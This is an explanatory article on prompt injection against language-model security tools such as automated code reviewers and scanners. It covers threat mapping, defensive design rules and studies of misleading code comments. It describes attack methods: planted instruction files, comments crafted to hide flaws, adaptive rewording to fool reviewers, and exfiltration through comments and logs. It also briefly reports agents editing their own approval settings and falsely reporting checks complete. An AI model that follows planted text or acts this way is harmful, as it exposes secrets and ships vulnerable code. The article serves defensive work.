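# Language models in cybersecurity tools: attacks on agentic code analysis and how to build systems that withstand them

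## What language models do in security tools, and why attackers can reach them

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, a fragment at a time, what text is likely to follow. Security teams use language models to look for flaws in source code, review proposed changes, explain what a suspicious file does, search logs for signs of a break-in, attack networks with the owner's permission, and write fixes. The work suits a model because most of what a security analyst handles is text or converts easily into text. But much of that text comes from the people the analyst is trying to catch. Malware authors write the files being analyzed, intruders leave entries in the logs, and anyone with an account can propose a change to a public software project. An attacker who expects a model to process this text can write it to mislead the model.

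### Models, agents and the tools around them

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can process at once. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's question and any material the task requires, all as tokens (words or pieces of words). A large software project does not fit, so a tool that examines one has to choose which files to load or divide them among several models.

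A language model only produces text, so developers surround it with ordinary software, called a harness, that lets it act. The model can include a tool call in its output, which is a request in an agreed format to do something such as read a file or run a command. The harness checks the request against its permissions, carries it out if they allow it, and adds the result to the context window. The model then produces its next output from the longer text, and the cycle repeats. A language model that chooses and carries out actions in a loop like this is called an agent. The harness's permissions limit the damage an agent can do, and every file the agent opens becomes part of the text it uses to choose its next action.

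Agents work alongside older tools and often run them. A static analyser looks for faults in code without running it, either by applying fixed rules or by tracking how data flows through the program. GitHub's static analyser, CodeQL, builds a model of the code and queries it for vulnerability patterns, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records which ones crash it. A decompiler reconstructs approximate source code from a compiled program, usually without the original names and comments. A build pipeline, or CI/CD, automatically tests, reviews and releases code changes. Any detector in the pipeline can flag harmless code (a false positive) or miss a real fault (a false negative).

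### From explaining scripts to approving changes

The first products, released in 2023, explained things to people. Microsoft announced Security Copilot, an assistant for security analysts, that March, and in April VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service, added plain-language summaries of what submitted scripts appeared to do. In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a review that starts automatically when someone opens a pull request (a proposed change to a repository, the store of a project's files and their history), as Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes. By March 2026 the company was sending a team of agents to each pull request, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). At the end of April, Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) announced Claude Security, which scans whole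 repositories. In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a programme that combines its models, outside partners and its coding agent Codex, which the company called "an agentic harness", according to The Hacker News (2026). Since October Claude Security has run one full scan and then checked each later change, according to KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026). Claude Ship, a set of agents that review changes, repair them and, where a team's policy permits, approve them, followed in November. In three years the input grew from one script to a whole project with its history, and the output changed from an explanation for a person to a decision that other software can act on.

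### What each job lets a model read and do

Sorting alerts from a static analyser is the most limited of these jobs. The model reads each alert and the surrounding code, then ranks the alert or marks it as a false positive. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes a plugin for the company's scanner, Codex Security, that does this for findings from scanners, public advisories, ticketing systems and bug-bounty reports (submitted by outside researchers hoping for a reward). The model only needs to be able to attach a label, but a wrong label can hide a real flaw.

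Finding vulnerabilities directly takes far more reading. Claude Security traces data across files and repositories and reads the change history to find faults that depend on several pieces of code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, each finding passes an adversarial check before the team sees it, and every patch needs human approval. According to an Anthropic overview also titled *Claude Security*, the product can access only the repository a team connects it to. Anthropic also offers a plugin that runs on a developer's own machine. According to its documentation, some agents map the architecture, draw up a threat model (an account of who might attack the system and how) and look for flaws, while separate agents review each finding. The scan adds a folder of reports to the repository and changes nothing else. Anthropic notes that the plugin works best in a mode where the agents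 proceed without a permission prompt at each step. This is convenient, but it also removes a chance for a person to notice something odd.

Anthropic warns in the same documentation that two scans of the same code can produce different findings. Buyers used to static analysers should expect this, because a model's output varies from run to run, whereas fixed rules return the same alerts for the same code. Anthropic advises customers to keep their static analysis, and GitHub runs its AI scan alongside CodeQL and drops any AI findings that duplicate a CodeQL alert.

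The makers also claim fewer false positives than rule-based tools, but most of the evidence is their own. Anthropic says thousands of organisations have found more than a million vulnerabilities with Claude Security. KIberblick points out that nobody has independently checked this figure. OpenAI concedes that faster discovery leaves open-source maintainers sifting through thousands of reports, many of them low-quality false positives. One remedy is to have the agent run the program as well as read it. OpenAI's first five-day sprint with open-source projects produced reusable fuzzing workflows, and the pipeline it described in November 2026 reproduced suspected Linux flaws in a sandbox (an isolated environment), as The Indian Express (2026) reported.

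An outsider's text reaches the model soonest in code review. The model reads the changed lines, usually the change's title, description and comments, and often much more. Claude Security's agents, for example, read the whole repository for context even when scanning a single change, according to the tool's entry in Anthropic's plugin directory. Smith (2026) reported in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* that since December 2026 Claude Security has also worked inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's build-pipeline service, and placed its findings and recommended fixes in the pull request.

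Reviewing agents' permissions vary widely, even within one product. In Claude Ship, the Code Review agent posts findings. PR Steward pushes fixes to the proposed change but cannot approve or merge it. Claude Approvals can approve changes under a policy that the team keeps as a file in the repository, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). Anthropic reports that on its own Claude Code team, merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share later reverted fell by over 40%. Automated review was only one layer of that team's process, and teams revert changes for many reasons besides security, so the revert rate is a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities got through. Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss some vulnerabilities and advises most customers to start in a mode where the approving agent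 only observes, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

In malware analysis, the analyst assumes that the whole input is hostile. The model reads scripts, decompiled code, text strings from the file and records of what the file did in a sandbox, and returns a summary or a label. An agent may also operate the decompiler or write small scripts to unpack hidden parts of the file.

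Outsiders choose the content of many log fields, including the URL a visitor requests, the user name in a failed login and the user-agent string a browser sends. A model that reads logs may also search other records and, if the operator allows it, close an alert, disable an account or disconnect a machine from the network.

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. An agent running one reads whatever the target sends back. It needs broader permissions than in any of the other jobs because it has to scan networks, run exploits and try the credentials it finds. According to OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity*, such work falls under Daybreak Red, which requires additional verification and access controls, while Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as code review and vulnerability investigation.

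To patch a finding, the model reads the report, the faulty code and the tests, writes a change, and usually has to run the project to check that the change works. Anthropic's plugin drafts each patch in a scratch copy of the repository. A second agent then runs the project's tests, if there are any, and checks the change for new faults. The plugin delivers the patch only if the second agent approves it, and a person decides whether to apply it. GitHub has a similar process for code written by coding agents, according to its *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). It runs CodeQL, checks new dependencies and searches for exposed passwords and keys, and the agent tries to fix any problems before it finalises the pull request.

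Software already tracks many of the fixes as well. OpenAI reports that by June 2026 Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million commits (recorded changes) in over 30,000 codebases. It says human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had automatically marked over 500,000.

An organisation can acquire a model in this position without choosing to buy one, because security vendors are building models into their existing tools. Anthropic names CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security and Palo Alto Networks among the vendors doing this with its Opus 4.7 model, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar programme for partners' products and security operations.

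### Why a model does not keep instructions apart from data

Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction or as authoritative. The term dates from 2022 and borrows from SQL injection, a much older attack on websites that query a database in the language SQL. The two attacks are similar only up to a point. If a web application carelessly pastes a visitor's search term into a database command, the visitor can type a piece of SQL that changes what the command does. An application built on a language model makes a similar mistake when it pastes a stranger's document in after its own instructions.

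Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, but prompt injection has no equivalent remedy. In a parameterised query, the application sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the command's structure before it processes the text, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's document as one sequence of tokens and computes the next token from all of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues from this that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". He wrote the piece in December 2025 because he kept meeting security professionals who assumed that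 prompt injection could be fixed in a similar way to SQL injection.

Developers can lower the chance that an injection works by training a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, marking untrusted text as data, or running a detector over the input. David C describes all three as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not contain one. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request without limit. He concludes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. His account of how current models process text is solid, but this conclusion is a forecast, and he words it as one. Even if he is wrong about the future, some risk remains today after every filter, and system designs have to allow for it.

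He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary one by making it check whose authority it is acting on, but a model cannot do this dependably if it cannot reliably tell whose words it is following.

Security work adds a problem that the comparison with SQL does not cover. A parameterised query stops a visitor's text from running as a command, but it does not make the text true. A code reviewer needs to read comments, names and documentation, because in code written in good faith they explain why a line that looks dangerous is safe. If a comment falsely states that another component has already checked the input, a model that relies on it may miss a real vulnerability. The comment contains no instruction, so even a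 perfect barrier between instructions and data would not solve this problem. Telling the model to ignore everything the author wrote in plain language would discard evidence it needs.

### What a model adds to an old weakness

Security tools were targets long before any of them contained a language model. Virus scanners and network analysers open hostile files by design, and the code that parses those files has bugs. In 2017, Natalie Silvanovich and Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero reported a flaw in Microsoft's malware protection engine that let an attacker take over a computer when the engine scanned a specially made file. Attackers also disguised their code so that no detection rule matched it.

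Exploiting a parser bug usually takes skill with malformed data, and the attack stops working once the vendor fixes the faulty code. Text aimed at a model can sit in a well-formed file, and writing it may take no more than fluent English. Static analysers mostly ignore comments, although some let special comments suppress a warning, which relies on the same trust in the code's author on a smaller scale. With a model, any comment, file name or commit message can affect the result. An agent also has tools that an attacker can use through it, so the attacker need not supply any code. The older weaknesses remain, because the harness still runs parsers and decompilers on the same hostile files.

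### Wrong verdicts and hijacked agents

Attackers of these systems seek one of two results. In verdict manipulation, the attacker gets an analysis system to label dangerous code as safe, or safe code as dangerous. In agent hijacking, the attacker gets an agent to take actions that serve the attacker, such as running a command or sending out a password.

Verdict manipulation works even against a model with no tools, because the attacker only needs to change the verdict. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. Similarly, an attacker who submits a malicious code change wants a false negative. False positives can also help an attacker, because a large number of them can hide the one alert that matters or persuade a team to switch the tool off. An attack that produces a false negative can leave no visible trace, since a report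 with no findings looks the same whether the code was clean or the model was manipulated.

Ordinary accuracy figures do not measure how well a model resists deliberate deception. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities. But nobody wrote the programs in that test to trick the agent, so a model could score very well and still be misled by a false comment in the code.

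Hijacking has more requirements. The agent must hold a useful permission, and an attacker who wants to steal something also needs a way to get it out. When those conditions hold, David C says the worst case is the same as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Researchers have demonstrated hijacking on real products, including three review agents on GitHub that leaked access credentials, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its first automatic review tool on GitHub that it has not hardened the tool against prompt injection and that customers should use it only on pull requests they trust.

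The two failures are harder to separate when other software acts on a model's verdict. If an agent's approval is enough to merge a change, an attacker who deceives the agent can get code into the product without hijacking any tool calls. Requiring a certain number of approvals may not prevent this, because GitHub can count a bot's approving review toward the total, as Anthropic warns in a course for developers. Anthropic advises requiring a review from the people responsible for that part of the code. It also lets its own teams approve their product launches when Claude rates the risk as low enough. Even if Claude can't run anything in that arrangement, its rating decides whether anyone outside the team looks at the launch. An assessor therefore has to check what happens automatically after the model answers, as well as which tools it can call.

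## Mapping what the system reads, what it can do and who controls the input

To map a system's exposure, an assessor first lists every input and who can write to it, then every action the system can take and every secret it can reach. The assessor then traces each path from untrusted input (anything that someone outside the operator's control can write or change) to an action or a decision, and names the harm that could result. Tracing is the most valuable step because an attacker can combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) traced eight coding agents from their entry points to the possible consequences and found 15 security issues. By combining issues, they ran commands of their choice in five of the agents and extracted data from the user's machine in four, without any approval from the user. These agents were programming assistants,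 but a security agent that opens files and runs a shell has the same components.

### Inputs and the people who can write to them

The list of inputs should record what actually enters the context window, because a product's documentation may describe only part of it. Lee and colleagues put a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agents and their models and read the prompts. An assessor can do the same or ask the vendor for complete prompt logs. The list should also name the least trusted person who can change each input. If maintainers wrote a file but the tool reads the version in a stranger's proposed change, the stranger controls that input.

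Anyone who opens a pull request on a public repository controls more than the code. SafeDep's *Malicious Pull Requests* (2026) lists file paths, the title and description, the branch name, commit messages, comments, and the author names and email addresses on unsigned commits. Author names are easy to overlook, but an attacker can enter a maintainer's name, which may lead a model to treat the change as more trustworthy.

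Many repositories now contain files with instructions for agents working on the project. The harness often loads these files as guidance and gives them more authority than ordinary code. All eight agents that Lee and colleagues studied took rule files from the project folder, and seven added the contents to the prompt without notifying the user. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews an experiment in which attacks planted in these files succeeded 41% to 84% of the time, with data theft succeeding most often. The figures come from the original study, and Maloyan and Namiot did not rerun it. If a review bot loads the instruction file from a proposed change, whoever submitted the change can write part of the bot's instructions.

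Dependencies bring outside text into private repositories too. An honest maintainer who includes another project's code also imports its comments, documentation and file names. In three of the eight agents in *Takedown*, a directory listing alone could carry hostile text into the context window without the user doing anything or being notified.

The model also reads each tool's description and output. Many agents get extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software, and the model learns how to use each tool from its description. Maloyan and Namiot point out that a publisher can change a tool's behaviour after the customer has approved it, so the list should name whoever can still update the tool. It should also name whoever controls the tool's output. When an agent runs a test from a stranger's change, the stranger wrote the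 error message it returns. Visitors to a website likewise choose many of the fields in its logs.

Notes from an earlier stage are probably the hardest input to classify, because the system wrote them itself. A scanner may pass a map of the project from one agent to the next, and an agent running out of space in its context window may summarise its work and continue from the summary. If the earlier stage read hostile text, its notes can contain that text too, so they should get the lowest trust level of anything that went into them. Summaries can also go wrong without an attacker. According to Willison's *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, OpenAI caught some of its models writing instructions to themselves into these summaries during training.

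Saved files can carry an attack between stages in the same way. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* advises treating files uploaded by another workflow as untrusted, since their contents can come from an outsider's copy of the repository. SafeDep reports that in May 2026 an outsider's pull request to the TanStack project left poisoned packages in a shared cache, and the release pipeline later restored them.

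Some harnesses check who is allowed to start the agent, but this check doesn't establish who wrote the input. When a maintainer requests a review of a stranger's change, the request passes the check and the agent reads the stranger's text. The check can also be weak. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* describes two review tools that, once an operator had loosened the default settings, accepted outside bot accounts based on their names. OpenAI has since changed its tool, and Anthropic has clarified its documentation.

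### Actions, secrets and ways out

Default permissions differ so much between similar products that the assessor has to read each product's configuration. Wiz compared four tools that run models inside GitHub Actions. By default, GitHub's tool could not write files or run shell commands, while Google's could write files, push code, open pull requests and use a limited shell. Wiz advises treating a tool's permissions as a measure of the damage an injected prompt could do.

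An agent that can write files may be able to remove restrictions on itself. According to Maloyan and Namiot, GitHub Copilot could edit its own settings, including the one that turned off approval prompts for later tool calls, until Microsoft fixed this in August 2025. The list of actions should therefore include changes to the agent's own configuration. It should also include anything other software does automatically when it receives the verdict.

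The assessor should list the secrets the process can reach, which may be more than the operator meant to give it. For example, an earlier step in the pipeline may have logged in to a cloud service and left a credential file on the disk. Wiz found that models were more likely to expose files like these than the pipeline's declared secrets. In one test, Google's Gemini refused to publish a file's contents in a new issue but printed them in the workflow log. On a public repository, that log is a form of outbound access, meaning a way to send data to other systems. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) notes that a tool that loads an image from the web or offers a link for a person to click also provides outbound access.

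The mapping should also compare what each credential permits with what the job requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take.

### Tracing each path to a harm

Untrusted input can do damage by deceiving the model or by running as code. GitHub explains that copying a stranger's code onto a machine does not run it, but the next build or test command might. Configuration files and dependencies can also start the attacker's code. Installing a package may be enough, because npm packages can have scripts that run at installation, according to GitHub Security Lab. A review agent that runs the project's tests therefore gives outsiders a path to its shell even if nobody deceives the model.

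For any path that goes through the model, the assessor should assume that an attempt to deceive the model will succeed. Wiz starts from this assumption, and tests of published defences support it. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) reports that researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past 12 such defences, most with success rates above 90%. A filter can affect which path a team fixes first, but a filtered path should stay on the map.

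Most of the harms these paths can lead to fall into a few types. Missed vulnerabilities and floods of false alarms require the least access, since an outsider can cause either by submitting code. Code execution requires a shell or a build step, and theft of secrets requires a credential the agent can reach and a way to send it out. A harmful patch requires an agent that writes fixes, and reviewers may check it less carefully than a stranger's change because the security tool proposed it.

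Theft of unpatched findings is an easy threat to overlook. An attacker can use a scanner's results to locate vulnerabilities and sometimes to reproduce them, and the results stay useful until the team has fixed everything. Anthropic's plugin puts its reports in a folder in the repository, so anyone who can read that folder can read the findings. An agent that consults old findings to avoid repeating them has them in its context window while it reads untrusted code. If the agent can also post publicly, an attacker could plant instructions in that code to make it publish the findings.

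How much harm an attack does depends heavily on configuration. SafeDep compares two projects whose pipelines ran an attacker's code. At Datadog, the attacker reached one machine with narrow permissions and stole nothing. At Trivy, a token with broad permissions let the damage spread to about 10,000 downstream workflows within an hour.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, proposed a test that is quicker than a full map. It checks whether an agent has what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, follow its instructions to find private data and send that data out. Willison tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent all three. He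 distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

The trifecta rule is too strict for some security work. It would rule out a penetration-testing agent, which reads the target's replies, handles the credentials it finds and has to send traffic. It would also rule out a scanner that reads private code and looks up public advisories, even if the harness allowed requests only to a few fixed addresses. The rule is also too loose, because it covers only data theft. An agent with no private data could still delete files or close real alerts. Willison acknowledged this gap in November 2025 and welcomed a rule from Meta that covers more than data theft.

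Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: (A) it can process untrustworthy inputs, (B) it can access sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can communicate externally or change state, for example by editing a file or disabling an account. If a task needs all three, the agent must not run autonomously and has to be supervised by a person or some other reliable check. Meta adapted the idea from the trifecta and from a 2019 rule for the Chromium browser, which tells programmers to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

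Meta's examples show how a designer gives up one property. A travel assistant keeps A and B but asks the user to confirm before it books anything. A web researcher keeps A and C and runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions. An internal coding agent keeps B and C, and filters its data by author so that it reads only trusted material.

Security tools can rarely avoid untrusted input as the coding agent does, because reading it is the job in malware analysis and in the review of outsiders' changes. These tools therefore have to give up B or C. But an agent that reads logs and disconnects infected machines needs all three properties, and waiting for a person to approve each step delays the response while an attack is under way. Meta concedes that its rule fits poorly where human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

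The rule is too loose about misleading responses, which matter more in these tools. Meta sets aside "misinformation in the agent's response" as one of the less serious results of prompt injection. That may be reasonable for a travel assistant, but a security scanner's purpose is to produce that response. A model that only reads code and returns a label has property A and perhaps B, so it satisfies the rule, but prompt injection can still make it mark a serious flaw as a false positive.

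Meta also allows an agent to change properties partway through a session. For example, it could browse the internet first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This would stop a hostile page from getting secrets sent out, but the page's text would remain in the context window and could still distort the verdict. Starting a new session does not help much if the agent then reads notes from the old one.

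An assessor also has to interpret property B broadly. A bot that reads strangers' code (A) and can approve changes (C) has B too, even if it holds no secrets. Its approval can put code into a product, so the product counts as a sensitive system.

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web security flaws, published a much broader catalogue. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory or context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Several of these fall outside both the trifecta and the Rule of Two. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example of a cascading failure in which a detection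 agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, and other defence agents accept the alert and shut systems down. Its example of misplaced trust is an assistant that wrongly reports that a check is complete, which leads an employee to approve a fraudulent payment. A false report that a patch has passed its tests would work the same way.

The OWASP list has no pass-or-fail criteria for a design, and its entries overlap. An attack in which a pull request gets a reviewing agent to run a command falls under goal hijacking, tool misuse and unexpected code execution. The list has no separate entry for false verdicts, although Sotiropoulos includes manipulated outputs under goal hijacking. It is most useful after the tracing, as a check for risks the assessor has missed.

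### A reviewer for outsiders' changes, in its unsafe form

One example is a bot that reviews outsiders' changes to a public repository. It has a shell with internet access, a repository token, permission to post comments and a model API key, which lets it call the model at the key owner's expense. It keeps a file of notes on the project between reviews, and nobody approves its individual steps.

The bot's builder has a practical reason to give it too much access. When a change comes from an outsider's copy of the repository, GitHub's ordinary trigger for pull requests, `pull_request`, supplies only a read-only token and withholds other secrets, so the bot could neither call its model nor post a comment. A second trigger, `pull_request_target`, supplies the secrets and a token with write access. GitHub explains that a workflow started this way runs only trusted code from the main repository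 by default, but this builder overrides that default by fetching the outsider's version and running its tests.

GitHub has added two protections against this pattern. A default policy blocks the `pull_request_target` trigger in public repositories that have no applicable policy of their own. GitHub scheduled enforcement to begin on 2 December 2026 for repositories already using the default. The standard checkout step also does not fetch an outsider's pull request unless the workflow's author sets an option with "unsafe" in its name. The builder in this example has opted out of both protections. Other triggers, such as a new comment on an issue, can create the same exposure.

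| Input | Who can write to it | Path | Harm | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed code, comments and names | Anyone with an account | Model reads a false reassurance and posts a clean review | Missed vulnerability | Yes |
| Harmless code that looks faulty | Anyone with an account | Model posts many warnings | Flood of false alarms | Yes |
| Title, description and commit messages | Anyone with an account | Model follows planted text and uses the shell | Code execution | Yes |
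| The same text | Anyone with an account | Agent reads the API key or token and sends it out by comment, log or web request | Stolen secrets | Yes |
| Tests, build scripts and new dependencies | Anyone with an account | Shell runs them without the model being deceived | Code execution and stolen secrets | Yes |
| Instruction file in the proposed change | Anyone with an account | Harness loads it as guidance for the model | Any harm the bot's permissions allow | Yes |
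| Any text that hijacks the agent | Anyone with an account | Agent uses the write token to push a change | Harmful patch | Yes |
| Notes from earlier reviews | Anyone whose change the bot has reviewed | Planted text affects the next review | Missed vulnerability in someone else's change | Yes |
| Existing flaws the bot notices | No attacker needed | Bot describes them in a public comment or log | Exposure of unpatched findings | Yes |
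| Workflow file on the main branch | Maintainers | It sets the trigger and permissions | None from an outsider's edit before merging | No |

This bot fails both quick tests. The code is public, but the credentials and any unpublished findings are private. Outsiders supply the text the bot reads, and data can leave through the comments, the log and the shell. The bot also has all three of Meta's properties and runs without supervision.

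The later redesign removes the shell and keeps both credentials where the agent cannot reach them, which would close the paths to code execution and stolen secrets. If the bot could then only read the code change and post a review comment, it would satisfy the Rule of Two, but an outsider could still add a code comment that persuades the bot to overlook a vulnerability.

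## Misleading text in source code and the missed vulnerability

A false reassurance in a comment is hardest to catch when it concerns code the model can't see. Suppose a function copies data into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the data's length. The function is safe if every caller checks the length first. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to overwrite the neighbouring memory. A comment saying that the callers check the length would resolve this concern if it were true, but a model that sees only this function can't verify it.

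A model in this position can report the function anyway, which produces false positives wherever the comment is accurate, or it can accept the comment and risk missing a real flaw. If the harness allows, it can also read the callers. That settles a claim about other code in the repository, but not a claim that a network gateway filters the input or that a security team approved the function last year, because the model cannot access the evidence for those claims.

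Names carry information in the same way. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what short Python programs would output, then replaced the names in the programs with meaningless placeholders. Accuracy fell by an average of 8.2 percentage points on programs whose functions had descriptive names, and by 2.4 points on programs whose functions already had generic names. The models were evidently using the descriptive names to work out what the code did, so a misleading name could cause them to misinterpret it.

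### A large test in which fixed comments made little difference

The most reassuring evidence comes from *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, February 2026), which tested 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability. The programs covered 91 types of flaw, and Thornton rated 83 of them critical or high in severity.

Thornton prepared up to eight variants of each program that differed only in their comments. One had no comments, one had accurate comments that warned of the flaw, and one had neutral descriptions. Another had comments that misdescribed the code, for example by naming a safe technique that the code did not use. The main adversarial variant had comments claiming that someone had already reviewed the code or that a control elsewhere dealt with the risk. Thornton made the other three variants for only 30 of the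 programs. They used detailed fake approval records, long comments that drew attention to harmless code, and false technical arguments that cited real standards.

Five commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, reviewed all the variants. Three open models reviewed only the bare code and the main adversarial variant. The primary experiment consisted of 9,366 evaluations.

The commercial models found 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities in bare code, and the open models found 53% to 72%. The main adversarial comments did not cause a statistically significant change in any model's miss rate. The changes ranged from a decrease of five percentage points for the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to an increase of about four points for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The three elaborate variants were no more effective than the simpler one.

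The type of flaw affected detection more than the comments did. Even with no comments in the code, four of the five commercial models missed a login check whose running time leaked secret data. Three missed a race condition, a flaw in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

The comments still coincided with some individual failures. In 14 cases, a commercial model found a flaw in the bare code and missed it in the adversarial variant. Three of these cases involved the same faulty authorization check in Java. When Thornton told the models to treat comments as untrusted and rely on the executable code, the count fell to 4. It was 10 with a prompt that made the models trace data through the program in fixed steps.

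### What Thornton's result leaves open

A non-significant result on 100 programs does not rule out a modest effect. Thornton regards a five-point rise in the miss rate as large enough to matter in practice, but if a model had missed five more vulnerabilities and found no new ones, the p-value would have been 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The study had a good chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Thornton also ran each condition only once, so some of the changes in either direction may be variation between runs.

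The programs were much easier to review than most real software. Thornton wrote them all, typically as single files of 15 to 60 lines. The 30 programs with the elaborate variants were easier still. They included no Java, and the models found 98.0% of their flaws in bare code, compared with 90.5% for the other 70. The finding that elaborate deception adds nothing therefore applies mainly to flaws that models rarely miss.

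The scoring could also have hidden some misses. Thornton counted a flaw as detected if the model's answer contained any keyword from a list, so an answer that merely repeated a keyword from the comment would count. An audit of 14 answers from the elaborate variants found one such case. The benchmark also contained no safe programs, and Thornton did not measure false positives, so the study cannot show how comments affected the rate of false alarms.

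The biggest limitation is that Thornton wrote the comments in advance and never revised them in response to a model's answers. A real attacker may be able to submit a change, read the review and try again.

### Results that point the other way

Thornton contrasts this result with CodeCrash, in which Lam and colleagues reported an average relative loss in accuracy of 23.2% across 17 models. At that rate, a model that had answered 60% of the questions correctly would fall to about 46%. Thornton attributes the loss to misleading natural language, but changes to the structure of the code make up half the weight of the average. Misleading comments alone caused a loss of 24.1%.

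Those figures come from models that answered immediately. When the models worked step by step, the overall loss fell to 13.7% and the loss from misleading comments fell to 14.9%. Telling models to ignore comments barely helped those that answered immediately. The instruction helped DeepSeek-V3 much more when the model reasoned first, raising its accuracy on one set of programs from 70% to 82%. That was still below the 92% it scored on the same programs without the comments.

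Most of the changes had little effect on models built to reason at length, but comments containing a plausible wrong answer badly misled some of them. On the harder programs, these comments lowered the score of OpenAI's o3-mini by 28 points at its high-effort setting and that of DeepSeek-R1 by less than one point. Longer reasoning alone is evidently not a dependable protection.

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that fixed comments flipped 3% to 17% of correct verdicts at four research detectors, while adaptive comments flipped over 90%. It also found that instructions to distrust comments helped little.

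Research detectors may be easier to mislead than the best commercial reviewers, but products have also failed against similar attacks. According to Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from production review pipelines by repeatedly refining the text that accompanied a pull request. Blunt text sometimes backfired because the model treated it as a warning sign.

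### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because the tasks differ. A model predicting a program's exact output has to get every step right, so one false hint can spoil the answer, whereas a security reviewer only has to notice the flaw. Many of Thornton's programs contained a familiar kind of flaw, such as a database command built from a visitor's text, which a model can recognise as dangerous regardless of the comment beside it. Most of the models in CodeCrash were also from 2024, which is another reason not to apply its percentages directly to a current code reviewer.

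What a model is told about code sways its verdict more when a flaw takes reasoning to detect than when it has a recognisable pattern. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, kept the code fixed and changed what they told eight models about it, such as who wrote it or what an earlier scan had found. Verdicts on flaws that take reasoning moved 1.3 to 2 times as much as verdicts on the others. Division by zero and use of memory after the program has released it were among the flaws most affected by how the code's author was described. Whether such code is dangerous often depends on what happens elsewhere in the program, where a claim the model can't check has the most influence.

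An average can also hide changes that cancel out. In Thornton's test, the open model Llama 3.3 missed 12 flaws in the adversarial variant that it had found in bare code, but found 11 that it had missed, for a net change of one point. When Shahriar and colleagues attributed vulnerable code to a senior security engineer instead of a junior developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 12 verdicts from vulnerable to safe and 15 from safe to vulnerable.

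The average effect of misleading comments is the wrong measure of risk because an attacker cares about one vulnerability. If a comment's wording can push individual verdicts in either direction, an attacker who can try several wordings needs only one that works on the flaw they want to hide. Adaptive comments could therefore have a very high success rate even if fixed comments have a near-zero average effect.

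Shahriar and colleagues also show why a study needs safe code as well as vulnerable code. The context they added mostly changed how often a model flagged code as vulnerable, whether or not it was, so detections and false alarms rose or fell together. Precision, the share of the model's warnings that were correct, hardly changed. A prompt that makes a model flag more code can therefore look like an excellent defence in a test that contains only vulnerable programs.

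The evidence suggests that a generic comment saying the code is safe, placed above an obvious flaw, will rarely fool a strong model. The evidence is much less reassuring when the flaw is subtle and the attacker can test comments against the same reviewer. None of these studies tested such adaptive comments against all of Thornton's models on the same programs, so the size of the gap between generic and adaptive comments is unknown for those models.

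### Distraction through the code itself

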